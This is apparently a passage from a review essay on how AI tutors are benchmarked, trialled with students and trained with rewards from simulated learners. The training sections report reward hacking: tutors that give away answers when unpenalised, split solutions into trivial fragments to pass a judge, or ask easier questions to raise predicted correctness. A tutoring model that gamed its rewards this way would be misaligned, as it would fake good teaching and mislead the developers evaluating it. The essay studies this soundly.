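Because trials are slow, developers often compare tutoring models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can solve maths problems, ask guiding questions, judge a student's solution, find its first mistake and reach the right answer after a student has given a wrong one. In the two remaining tasks, models write a tutor's next reply, once with simple instructions and once with detailed advice on teaching.

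To score the replies, Macina and colleagues trained a reward model to rate replies that guide students with questions and hints above ones that give away the answer. A model's score is the share of its replies that the reward model rates above a human teacher's. Qwen2.5-Math, a small model specialised in maths, solved 88% of the problems but scored only 6% for teaching. LearnLM, a Google model built for teaching, solved 94% and scored 64%. Macina and colleagues see a trade-off between solving problems and teaching, although LearnLM did well at both.

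The reward model reliably distinguishes expert tutors' replies from novices', but its training data didn't include whether students learned from them. It would probably give the reply with the 1,000-person example a low score for giving away the answer, even though a similar method helped beginners in the South Korean trial. Instructions can also raise a model's score. GPT-4o's rose from 50% to 82% when its prompt listed behaviours such as asking guiding questions. Macina and colleagues suggest using the benchmark to decide which models to test with people.

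Always rewarding hints is a mistake if some students need a harder problem instead of more help. A user who still says 99% may need to see the full count, while one who has just worked out 2% may be ready for a problem about a new disease. *TutorMoments* (2026), from the American research organisation the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tries to measure whether models can tell which one a student needs. Experienced maths teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions and marked moments when the tutor should have given support or asked for harder thinking. At each marked moment, a model takes over from the tutor and talks to a simulated student for five turns.

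Each score is the share of suitable moments in which the model did the right thing without helping too much. The human tutors in the transcripts scored 0.458 for giving support and 0.182 for asking for harder thinking. Teachers had looked for moments when the tutoring could have been better, so these low scores don't show that models teach better than people. Models told only to tutor well tended to help too much. All seven models improved with a prompt that described when to help and when to hold back, but that prompt also revealed what the benchmark rewards.

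*When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues) gives reasons to treat the scores as approximate. When several teachers judged the same moment, they all agreed 68% of the time on whether it called for support, and 63% of the time on whether it called for harder thinking. Claude Opus 4.8, the language model that did the scoring, recognised 90% of the cases where teachers thought a tutor had given support, but only 55% of those where they thought the tutor had asked for harder thinking. It was also one of the seven models tested, and models may favour their own writing.

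The simulated student is another weakness because it tended to learn unrealistically well, even though Zhang and colleagues let it read the whole original transcript to help it keep the real student's misconceptions. They therefore score only what the tutor does, and Ai2 acknowledges that the scores don't measure whether a real student learned.

Another benchmark, *TutorBench*, has 1,490 examples written or chosen by experts, some of which ask for an explanation that fits a student's particular confusion. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* presents 1,596 tutoring replies that people labelled on eight aspects of teaching. All of these benchmarks are proxies for learning. A developer could check a proxy by having students learn from several models and seeing whether the higher-scoring models produce larger learning gains.

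### OpenAI's measurement suite

In March 2026, OpenAI announced a way of measuring learning through ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which the company developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE group. It has five parts:

- instructions that make ChatGPT follow a particular teaching approach
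- classifiers that find "learning moments" in conversations, after the removal of identifying details
- graders that score whether the learner achieved their goal and whether the teaching was sound
- graders that follow the same learner over time, looking at things like persistence
- standard tests from other organisations, which learners take in ChatGPT before, during and after they have access

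The suite grew out of a trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides learners instead of just answering. More than 300 university students prepared for exams with either study mode or ordinary online resources, and the results were mixed. OpenAI concluded that exam scores after a short session don't show how people learn over months, including whether they become more persistent or more dependent on the model.

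That is a fair criticism of short trials, but the classifiers and graders can only assess people who use ChatGPT, so they can't score a comparison group that studies without it. Only the standard tests, and exam results where schools provide them, can cover both groups. But the standard tests measure broad abilities such as memory and critical thinking, so a student could do well on them and still think that 99% is the chance of being ill.

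Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. Using other organisations' tests partly addresses this concern. To address it for the graders that score learners' conversations, OpenAI would have to show that learners with higher scores also improve more on independent tests taken without help.

OpenAI and its partners are running a randomised trial to validate the suite, and planned to study it with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted at the launch that no long-term results had been published. OpenAI's November report on its work with governments still contained no measurements of learning, according to a Korean summary, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026).

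OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes an experiment with over 1,000 students in which access to ChatGPT improved their work on a university assignment. This result is evidence about the students' performance rather than their learning.

The November report warns that usage and satisfaction aren't evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that suppliers can't veto. Low satisfaction isn't evidence that people failed to learn, either. In a survey of 182 people, a learning app for Estonian students scored only 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction, but it may still have taught them something.

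### Understanding that tests miss

A correct answer doesn't always mean that someone understands. In one TutorMoments transcript, a tutor asked what 4/4 means, and the student only repeated "four fourths". The tutor explained that the same number over the same number equals 1, then asked about 2/2, 3/3 and 4/4. The student got all of them right, but could have applied the rule without knowing why four quarters make a whole.

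The medical problem has the same weakness. A user could get 17% by putting new numbers into a remembered procedure, then use that procedure where it doesn't apply. If someone takes the test because they have symptoms, their chance of being ill was probably higher than 1 in 1,000 before the test, so the answer of 2% would be too low. A good test of understanding could include such a patient and have the user judge whether the calculation still applies.

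Tests can also miss real understanding. A user who divides wrongly may still know that most positive results for a rare disease are false, and sensibly ask for a second test. For many patients, knowing this matters more than calculating the exact figure of 17%. Asking people to explain their answers would reveal more in both cases, but explanations take longer to mark and favour people who write well. The problem is probably worse in subjects like history, where there may be several good answers. Adak and colleagues note that most research on AI tutors concerns subjects such as maths and programming, where correctness is comparatively easy to check.

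### Quick checks in an ordinary chat

People who ask an assistant about a medical result won't take a pre-test and come back in a month, but they might answer one short question.

| Question after the explanation | A good answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "What if 1 person in 100 had the disease?" | About 17% | The user can copy the method from the screen |
| "If the disease were more common, would a positive result be more worrying or less?" | More | A guess is right half the time |
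| "What does the 99% tell you?" | The share of ill people who test positive | The user can repeat the reply's wording |
| "A friend subtracts 5% from 100% and gets 95%. What went wrong?" | The 5% is a share of healthy people, not of positive results | The answer is harder to mark |

Any of these could help the assistant decide what to explain next. They measure learning less well, because the user can still see the explanation and there is no pre-test. Asking a few days later in a new conversation would measure it better, as long as users had agreed to it.

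A developer can't learn much about one person's understanding from a single question, but could randomly assign users to two versions of a model and compare the groups' success rates. Distinguishing a 55% success rate from a 50% one takes about 1,560 answers per version. If only one user in 20 responds, the developer has to question roughly 31,000 users of each version, which is feasible for a large company.

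Adding more users won't help if the two versions of the explanation lead different kinds of people to answer. A polished explanation might make confused users think they have understood and skip the question, so that most of the answers come from people who did understand. The developer could check for this by paying a smaller random group to answer and comparing their results with the volunteers'.

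## What trials of AI tutors show about learning

Students can do much better work with an AI tutor and still do no better, or even worse, on their own. The best-known evidence is a trial with nearly 1,000 high school maths students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). During practice sessions, one group used GPT Base, a plain chat interface to GPT-4, and another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school, GPT Tutor also included input from teachers, and a third group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. The students later worked without AI.

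| | Grades during practice, compared with no AI | Later grades without AI, compared with never having had it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students using GPT Base copied its answers even when they were wrong, and misjudged how much they had learned. Solution handover, in which a tutor gives away the answer or leaves only a trivial step, lets students skip the work they would have learned from.

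GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but it didn't clearly teach students anything extra. Students who used it earned practice grades more than double those of students without AI, yet did no better afterwards. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them answers. The trial also can't separate the effect of the hints from that of the teachers' input.

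### Explanations written in advance

A model's explanation can teach people something even if it doesn't adapt to them. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. They worked on problems in one of four areas, from elementary algebra to statistics.

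Only the people with ChatGPT's help learned significantly more than those without help. The difference between the ChatGPT and tutor groups was not significant, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT explained better than the tutors. With about 91 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more. Oreopoulos and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT's help had quality problems, so a person had to check it.

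Prepared explanations like these are a useful standard for AI tutors, because a tutor that adapts to each learner is worth the extra trouble only if it teaches more than a good explanation that everyone can read.

### Tutors that ask questions

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial that Google and the maths platform Eedi ran with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong received help, then tried it again. Some read a prepared hint about their particular mistake. The others chatted with a tutor, and the platform randomly assigned each conversation to a human or to LearnLM. One of 17 expert tutors checked each message from LearnLM before the student saw it.

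| What students did after the help | Prepared hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the same question on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Solved that question or one of the follow-up questions | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Solved the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutors led hints by about 26 percentage points when students retried the same question, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. Much of what looked like better learning in the conversation therefore didn't carry over to new material. Because the next topic built on the previous one, its first question is a reasonable test of whether the help was useful later, but it doesn't test whether students still remembered the idea weeks afterwards.

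LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is promising but uncertain. The researchers' 95% interval runs from a 1.4-point disadvantage to a 12.4-point advantage, and they estimate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM has any advantage.

This trial also compared a human working with an AI to a human working alone. The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's messages after changing at most two characters, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. But when they did step in, 44.3% of their edits adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor described students who had solved the problem and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking them to explain their answer. LearnLM might have taught students less if the tutors had not been there to intervene.

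In Google's largest trial so far, no human checked the AI's messages. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports results for 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools. Over eight weeks, some of them used Guided Learning, a Gemini setting designed to build understanding before giving answers. Their final maths scores were 0.258 standard deviations above the control group's, enough to lift an average student above about 60% of that group.

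Ghahramani equates this eight-week gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure in years is large because the conversion implies that students normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in a year. The gain is substantial even without the conversion.

Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. But teachers designed the lessons and led discussions. They also used Gemini to prepare, which gave them new ways to explain topics such as fractions. Many stopped lecturing and moved around the room to help students working in pairs. All of this could have improved learning, so the result is evidence for the whole programme.

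Students who started with stronger maths skills gained the most. This may be because guiding questions are most useful to people who know enough to answer them, while beginners need more support, as research on expertise reversal suggests. Stronger students may also have been better readers or more comfortable with computers. The published summary doesn't give enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

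In OpenAI's trial of study mode, exam results varied by subject. The control group studied with Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. After study sessions of about 40 minutes, students offered study mode scored roughly 15% higher than the control group in microeconomics. In neuroscience there was no distinguishable difference, though technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

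The trial included two versions of study mode that guided students in slightly different ways. Comparing them could have shown whether one way of explaining teaches more than another, but OpenAI's announcement compares each version only with the control group.

### A tutor beside the exercises

Khanmigo, an AI tutor on the learning platform Khan Academy, coaches students without giving answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy and Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued as usual, which in 14 schools included other maths software.

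Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more over a school year, and about 0.08 more in the second year. These averages include pupils who had since left the remedial sessions. The estimated gain from a full year of participation in the second year is 0.14 standard deviations.

Khan Academy suggests that the 0.14 could be the benefit of its platform and Khanmigo over other educational software. It is weak evidence about Khanmigo alone. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor found gains of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their time best. The Tennessee figure was 0.0072, so practice without the AI tutor could account for all of it.

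Pupils also rarely used Khanmigo. In the second year, 96% messaged it at least once, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of the messages required little thought.

| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A short answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
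| "idk", a request for the answer or something similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% |

When pupils took part, Khanmigo could find out what they were thinking. One pupil entered 48 for the area of a triangle, and Khanmigo asked how they got it. The pupil replied "6 x 8", so Khanmigo could point out that this was the area of a rectangle and ask what to do next for a triangle. But another pupil, asked about the rows and columns of a rectangle, just wanted the answer, because they had already got the question wrong and saw no point in doing it again.

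In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo easier to reach by having it open automatically, but the researchers found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it.

Younger children may need even more encouragement. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues ran two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools (*Access is Not Enough*). Nearly half of the children who were supposed to use it independently never did, despite having time set aside. Giving children a human tutor to keep them engaged increased their use of the platform, but Oreopoulos and Low note that it didn't raise their achievement.

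Oreopoulos and colleagues then tried a tutor that was much harder to ignore. More than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district spent a maths class on NUMI, a practice platform built for the experiment, which gave them all videos, exercises and feedback. After a mistake, pupils without AI saw a worked solution, while those with AI got a step-by-step walkthrough in which they had to answer smaller questions. Pupils with AI could also ask for help with the first step, which NUMI gave as a choice between the correct step and one based on a plausible misconception.

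Separately, the researchers randomly chose half the pupils and required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This gave those pupils a reason to understand their mistakes, because copying an answer wouldn't help them with the next question.

Among pupils who had to follow this rule, those with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They also took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. A week later, 40.2% of those with AI correctly answered a new question like the ones in the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without. The two groups did almost equally well on a question about a topic they hadn't practised, which suggests that the extra learning came from the exercise.

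This is encouraging but weak evidence. The difference of about three points was not quite significant (p = 0.065), and the researchers focused on the first exercise because fewer pupils reached the second. Without the three-in-a-row rule, the AI had almost no effect on what pupils remembered. Still, the difference is not trivial, because practising the first exercise improved later answers by only about 4.3 points among pupils with neither the AI nor the rule.

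The rule also shows that success during practice can be misleading. Among pupils without AI, it raised the share with three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but they did no better a week later. A developer who rewarded a tutor for such streaks could train it to produce them without improving learning.

### A chatbot that answers questions about a course

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the most negative result. In autumn 2025, their University of Maryland trial randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students in total, to teach with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4o that answers questions using course materials chosen by the instructor.

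Within the same course, students in sections with access to the AI tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in sections without it. Across all the courses, the difference was 0.29, but the statistical evidence was weaker. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university. Participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments also fell by 0.90 standard deviations in the same-course comparison. The October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, suggests that the AI may displace existing learning activities.

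Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, thinks many of the main claims are unsupported or wrong. Only about 15% of students with access ever used the chatbot, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. Most of this use came from one or two science and technology courses. Only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot set to guide students towards answers. The rest left it in the default mode, which gives answers directly.

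If the chatbot harmed only the students who used it, and 15% of students in the sections of the same course used it, the result would mean that those users lost about 0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 standard deviations on average. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, which is an implausible effect of asking a chatbot a few questions.

Access to an official chatbot could have affected students in other ways, such as by persuading some that AI was acceptable and leading them to use other tools. The university's records of its own chatbot wouldn't show that use. The result could also be due to chance, because there were only 15 instructors in each group, and instructors differ in how strictly they grade and how much they rely on the online course platform. Final grades may also include homework and quizzes, so they may not measure only what students can do unaided.

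The Maryland trial is poor evidence that explanations from an AI tutor harm learning, because most students never received one from the chatbot. It is still a reason to watch for students making less effort. Almost 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on students' own work.

### Design, use and displaced effort

A trial's result depends on how the tutor teaches, whether students use it, and what they would otherwise have done with their time. A tutor that explains well can still fail if students don't read the explanations or if reading them replaces more useful practice.

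The Turkish trial is the best evidence that design matters, since both versions gave students GPT-4 and only the plain one clearly harmed them. Stanford SCALE's review also found tools that encourage step-by-step reasoning more promising than general-purpose AI. Encouraging reasoning may also help when the tutor is human. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a trial by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which an AI advised human tutors during lessons. The tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, and their students' mastery of topics rose four percentage points.

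But withholding the answer is only a small part of explaining well. In the medical example, a tutor could withhold the 2% and keep asking about Bayes' theorem without finding the user's mistake.

A trial can miss the benefit of a good explanation if few students read it. If an explanation raises learning by 0.3 standard deviations for people who read it, but only one student in six does, the average for everyone with access rises by 0.05. A trial would need over 12,000 people to detect that reliably. Khanmigo might have explained mistakes well and still made no visible difference.

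Comparing heavy users of an AI tutor with light users doesn't show whether the tutor caused any difference in their scores. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of about 6,000 middle school pupils in Arizona with access to Goblins, an AI maths tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Teachers chose which pupils to give problems to instead of assigning them at random, so the frequent users may simply have been more motivated.

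Much of the harm in Turkey probably came from GPT Base doing work that students would otherwise have done themselves. Even a good explanation takes time, and without the three-in-a-row rule, NUMI's pupils completed about one fewer question in the first exercise when they had AI.

But students don't always put in less effort when they have AI. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* summarises a laboratory experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke, in which 334 university students prepared for an economics exam using either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. The researchers found that the tutor improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading. The exam came with incentives, which gave these students an immediate reason to study properly that homework may not.

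More engagement doesn't necessarily lead to more learning either. At UMass Amherst, economics students encouraged to use AI in a structured way were more engaged and confident than students in a section that barred it, but they did no better in exams. With only 57 students in total, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

### Whether adapting to the learner caused the gains

Most of these trials tested a whole product or programme, so they can't show whether fitting the explanation to the learner made the difference.

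| Comparison | What differed |
|---|---|
| GPT Tutor and GPT Base | Hints instead of answers, and input from teachers |
| Guided Learning and the control group | The AI, the lessons and the teacher's role |
| Khanmigo and usual remedial lessons | The practice software, the choice of exercises and the AI |
| LearnLM and prepared hints | A conversation instead of a fixed text |
| NUMI with and without AI | Interactive help instead of a worked solution |

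The UK trial comes close to testing adaptation but doesn't isolate it, because both groups got help that fitted their mistakes. Eedi had written its hints for particular wrong answers, and it gave LearnLM the student's answer with an explanation of the misconception behind it. The ten-point difference between the LearnLM and hint groups on the next topic is therefore better evidence that conversation helps than that diagnosis does. It also doesn't show whether LearnLM could have found the misconception itself, as an assistant in an ordinary chat would have to.

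NUMI comes closest to isolating the effect of the AI tutor, because pupils with and without it had the same videos and exercises. But the pupils with AI also answered extra questions and spent longer on each mistake. A fixed set of small questions that ignored how each pupil had gone wrong might have helped them just as much. None of these trials tested this by including a group whose tutor adapted to someone else's answers.

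Some evidence suggests that an AI tutor can teach well without knowing much about the individual student. In a trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), Harvard students took one physics lesson in an active-learning class and another with an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. Oreopoulos and Low report that students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, as measured by a test immediately afterwards. But KQED reports that Kestin didn't think AI was good at tasks that require knowing a lot about a person, such as what they have already learned in class or which metaphor might work for them.

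## Training tutoring models on simulated students

A developer could train a tutor on learning gains instead of people's preferences. The tutor would teach a student, the student would take a test, and the developer would reward the tutor for the student's improvement. But this requires far more students than most developers could recruit. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) report that a typical training run for their tutor, EDUARDO, includes about 25,600 conversations and takes 10 to 12 hours. After each conversation, the student attempts a test problem 16 times.

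Developers train tutoring models on simulated students, which are language models playing the learner. A simulated student can start again from exactly the same point with a different tutor, which a real student can't. Researchers wanted something similar long before chatbots could tutor. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) calls experiments the gold standard for comparing ways of teaching, but points out that they are expensive and that promising ideas often don't help. A tutor trained on simulated students may learn to teach them rather than people.

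### The assistance dilemma

A tutor has to give students enough help to keep them from getting stuck without doing the work for them. Koedinger and Aleven called this the assistance dilemma in 2007.

The timing of an explanation also matters. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites research by VanLehn and colleagues in which tutors' explanations worked best after students had got stuck. It also cites evidence that confusion can help people learn if they resolve it, but does harm if it turns into frustration or boredom. In the medical example, a user may learn more from the count of 1,000 people after first trying to say what the 99% means, but one who has already guessed wrong three times probably just needs the count.

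Macina and colleagues argue that language models usually help too much because their training text is full of questions followed directly by answers, and because preference training usually rewards one reply at a time. The researchers take this explanation from earlier work and don't test it.

When developers reward a tutoring model for how much students learn, they don't have to decide in advance how much help it should give. A hint gets a higher reward than an answer if students learn more from it. Researchers have tried three designs of this kind, each with a different test of what the student learned.

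### Rewarding a correct next answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, kept the pairs of better and worse replies used in preference training, but replaced the human raters. They took about 600 maths tutoring conversations and collected several possible replies for each of the tutor's turns, some by people and some by language models. One model then predicted whether the student would answer the tutor's next question correctly. GPT-4o rated the teaching, for example whether the reply identified the mistake and gave a hint without revealing the answer. The two numbers, each between 0 and 1, make up the score:

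score = λ × chance of a correct next answer + (1 − λ) × teaching rating

With λ at 0.5, both counted equally. If two replies' scores differed by more than 0.1, the higher-scoring one became the preferred reply in a training pair. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train a small Llama model on almost 9,700 of these pairs.

In one conversation, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen. The student forgets their cost and says Chloe makes $60 profit on each dozen.

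| Tutor | Reply | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Teaching rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Points out that Chloe had to buy the strawberries and says to try again | 33% | 4 out of 10 |
| GPT-4o | Works out the $5 profit on each half dozen and asks for the total | 59% | 10 out of 10 |
| Trained model | Asks what $50 divided by 2 is | 84% | 10 out of 10 |

The trained model's reply scores 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.92, and GPT-4o's scores about 0.80. Across all test conversations, the average predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% for the trained model, 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors.

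A tutor can raise this reward without teaching better, by asking easier questions. A student who doesn't know how to calculate a profit can still answer a question that only requires dividing 50 by 2. The teaching rating should discourage such questions, but GPT-4o gave this one full marks. Scarlatos and colleagues say that the model's questions usually demand more, but their example, how long it takes to download 200 GB at 2 GB per minute, also requires only a single division.

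The predictions are also hard to check. Two university students ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. On average they favoured the trained model's replies, but their rankings barely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06) or with the predictions (0.08). GPT-3.5 simulated the students in the original conversations, so the study never used a real student's answers.

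### Rewarding a solved problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded whole conversations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The tutor, a small Qwen model, discussed each maths problem eight times with a simulated student, a small Llama model. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem again several times with the conversation still in view. LLM judges checked whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether it had been helpful. The reward was

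reward = share of correct attempts − penalty (only if a judge rejects the conversation)

Suppose a simulated student succeeds 95% of the time after being told the answer and 60% of the time after good hints. If the penalty for telling the answer is 0.25, telling scores 0.70 and hints score 0.60, so training favours telling. If the penalty is 0.5, telling scores 0.45, so training favours hints. The developer therefore has to tune the penalty.

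| Penalty | Rise in the student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty for giving away the solution, training produced a tutor that nearly always did so. Larger penalties mostly reduced this, and the student's success rate fell too. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between student success and good teaching. But a student who can still see the answer can copy it, so the lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean the student learned less.

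Tutors trained with low penalties also split solutions into fragments such as "2+3=?", which leaves the student nothing to work out. The measured rate of giving away solutions therefore depends on what the judge counts. Macina and colleagues used a stricter judge to test a tutor trained with this method and found that it gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the model it was built from.

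### Testing the student on a new problem

For EDUARDO, Macina and colleagues changed the test so that it uses a different problem from the one the student was tutored on. If the test repeats the same problem and the student can see the conversation, the tutor's best strategy is to give the answer away. For example, a student who was told that the prime factors of 85,085 add up to 53 can copy 53 and get full marks. Copying doesn't work if the test asks about 34,034, where the answer is 50.

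Training on each problem has four steps:

1. Before any tutoring, the simulated student tries the new problem 16 times.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem. The tutor sees neither the new problem nor the official solution.
3. The software replaces everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)", and the student tries the new problem another 16 times.
4. An LLM judge checks that the tutor made no errors and didn't hand over the solution.

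The third step is needed because the simulated student doesn't learn as a person does. Training changes only the tutor, so the student can do only what it could already do, plus whatever the text it can see makes possible. If the tutor's explanation stayed in view, the student could follow it step by step. With the explanation hidden, the student has only its own messages, like someone allowed to bring their own notes to an exam but not the teacher's.

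The gain is the normalised gain if the student's success rate rises. Otherwise it is simply the rate afterwards minus the rate before. The reward is then

reward = gain × brevity factor, if the tutor passes both checks and the gain is positive

reward = gain, if the tutor passes both checks and the gain is zero or negative

reward = −0.2, if the tutor fails either check

If the student solves the new problem 25% of the time before the conversation and 55% afterwards, the gain is (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.4. The tutor gets the full 0.4 if it kept its messages short, but gets −0.2 if it made a false statement or gave away the solution, however much the student improved.

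The brevity factor discourages long messages. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the tutor has a budget of 150 tokens for each message and 512 for the private reasoning before it. A text of t tokens that exceeds its budget B counts for

1 / ( 1 + ((t − B) / B)² )

A 300-token message is twice the budget, so it scores 0.5. The brevity factor is the average score for the messages multiplied by the average score for the private reasoning. Longer texts have more weight in these averages, so short filler can't offset a long message. If every message had 300 tokens and the reasoning stayed within budget, the reward would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

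A tutor breaks the rule against solution handover by stating the answer before the student does, naming the key method before the student has tried anything, or laying out the whole solution so that only arithmetic remains. Phrasing the key step as a question before the student has made an attempt, such as "what do you get when you factor out x?", also breaks the rule. But the tutor may demonstrate the method on a different example. In the medical case, it could work through the counts per 1,000 people for another disease and then ask the user to do the same for their own test.

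### Why a better test wasn't enough

Macina and colleagues retrained their smallest model (4 billion parameters) with one part of the reward removed at a time to find out what each part contributed. The last column shows how often an automatic scorer preferred the model's message to the one a human teacher wrote at the same point in a conversation.

| Version | Simulated gain | Handed over the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
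|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reward | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| With the tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| With a test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| No training | 0.10 | 17% (unreliable) | 30% |

The two unreliable figures are probably too low because these models often used up their allowance on private reasoning and sent the student an empty message, which can't reveal anything.

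Without the checks, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, and the student gained about as much as before. The new test had removed the advantage of giving away the solution, but doing so still carried no penalty, so training did not eliminate it.

The simulated student also improved through its own attempts, whatever the tutor did. When the untrained model was the tutor, about 70% of its messages reached the student empty, and the student still gained 0.10. The student gained between 0.19 and 0.29 with all the competent tutors, and even with the tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations, it gained 0.13 and 0.14. Macina and colleagues therefore consider the simulated gain a weak way to rank tutors.

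This is a serious problem for replacing preferences with learning gains. The gains were supposed to measure which teaching works, but they barely distinguished teaching from giving students the answer. The checks did distinguish them, but they depend on an LLM judge applying a rule the researchers wrote. The rule is sensible, but it is based on the researchers' view of good teaching rather than on what students learned. Some beginners may learn more from a full solution to their own problem, since people with little prior knowledge benefit from more support.

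The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. On a second set of conversations, from Eedi, the version without checks was preferred to the human teacher 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the complete version.

### How the trained tutor teaches

The rise from 30% to 78% was measured with the MathTutorBench reward model, which gives higher scores to guiding questions, and no learner took part. The untrained model may also have scored badly partly because it often failed to finish a message. The largest EDUARDO model, with 27 billion parameters, had less room to improve. It rose from 82% to 89% on the same conversations and fell from 84% to 82% on the ones from Eedi.

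However, training changed how the largest model taught. In simulated conversations based on TutorMoments, requests for the student to justify something rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves, guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%.

In one of these conversations, the student had to decide which of two number sequences was arithmetic. Katie's added 2 each time, and Tom's multiplied by 2. EDUARDO asked for the key difference between them, and the student explained it. The untrained model explained the difference itself and told the student to check answer B, and the student replied "Okay."

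The tutor isn't explicitly rewarded for asking students for justification. Macina and colleagues think it learned to do so because students who write down their reasoning have better notes for the test. But the tutor was also told during training that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words, so training may have reinforced that instruction as well as producing new behavior.

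The tutor also stopped asking students to work independently. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help as a student improves. But each training conversation covers a single problem and the test follows automatically, so the tutor gets no reward for letting the student try another problem alone. In the medical example, such a tutor would probably never give the student the new case in which 1 person in 100 is ill.

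Prompting can produce some of the same changes without training. With instructions describing what TutorMoments rewards, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.92 for asking for harder thinking, and EDUARDO scored 0.67.

### Whether simulated students react like people

The simulated student used to train EDUARDO is a small model that gets many of the problems wrong without pretending to, so the tutor has real errors to deal with. But a model's errors may have different causes from a person's. If a simulated student got the medical question wrong because of a division error, the tutor would learn to check the division instead of asking what the 99% means.

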